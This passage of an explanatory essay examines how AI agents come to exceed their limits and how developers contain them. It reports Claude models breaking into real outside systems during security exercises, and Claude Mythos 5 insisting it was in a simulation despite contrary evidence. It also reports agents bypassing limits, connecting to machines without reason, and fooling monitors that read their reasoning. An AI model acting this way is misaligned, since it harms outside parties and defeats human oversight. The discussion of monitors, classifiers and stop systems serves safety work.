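A September 2026 Anthropic report on four of its own security incidents suggests that training can help. In these incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. In a simulated repeat of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

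The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. They might behave better on a real network, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too.

A model also has to recognise a limit before it can respect it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm.

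Clearer evidence changed Claude Mythos 5's behavior much less. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it was not, and stopped what it was doing only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. A model could similarly mistake a refusal that it should respect for a fault to repair. Developers can make that less likely by returning "the manager has blocked web searches" rather than a bare connection error.

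Long sessions add another difficulty, because a rule about failing gracefully does little good if the model no longer retains it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long sessions. Training them to retain instructions kept them within those instructions for longer.

### A way to ask or give up

A model can follow such a rule more easily if it has a way to stop. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic had not yet studied this incident in depth, and we can't conclude from a single case that a way to stop would have prevented the break-in. A better test would be to give the same agent a set of impossible tasks, with and without a way to stop, and count how often it bypassed a limit.

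An agent can also ask for more access, as Codex does before running a command that its sandbox would block. Documents have no such option under New SAFER. The office manager would be better off with a request to look up one exchange rate than with an unfinished spreadsheet or an agent that went online without permission.

However, a model that can ask for access won't necessarily do so. OpenAI's earlier models returned to the user when they reached a limit, but the newer one often kept trying. The outcome also depends on the person who answers, and few of the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused a clearly dangerous command. Requests for access are convenient for honest work, but there is little evidence so far that they stop a persistent agent from getting around a limit.

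### Stopping the run from outside

A short time limit suits PostScript conversions because few legitimate documents need more than a minute, but an agent may have good reason to work all day. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a time limit short enough to prevent the harm would also have stopped a lot of legitimate work, so a person or other software has to judge what the agent is doing.

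OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a harmful result. Its developers want it to consider "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. In one of the misses, the agent had no good reason to connect to its user's other machines or to try to connect to colleagues' machines, but did both. The comparison is rough because the replays did not always follow the original course. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several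 weeks.

Anthropic's equivalent uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to detect attempts to escape a test environment. It acts earlier, blocking the action before the tool call runs, and it also ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer in auto mode. But Anthropic ran these tests on incidents it already knew about, and future incidents may be different.

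OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops too, much as Sandlock refuses a request that it cannot evaluate reliably.

The 35 seconds, though short compared with a 10-hour run, start only when someone or something decides to intervene. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 incident until August. An agent can send a supplier's prices to a competitor in under a second, so the system has to block irreversible actions before the tool call runs.
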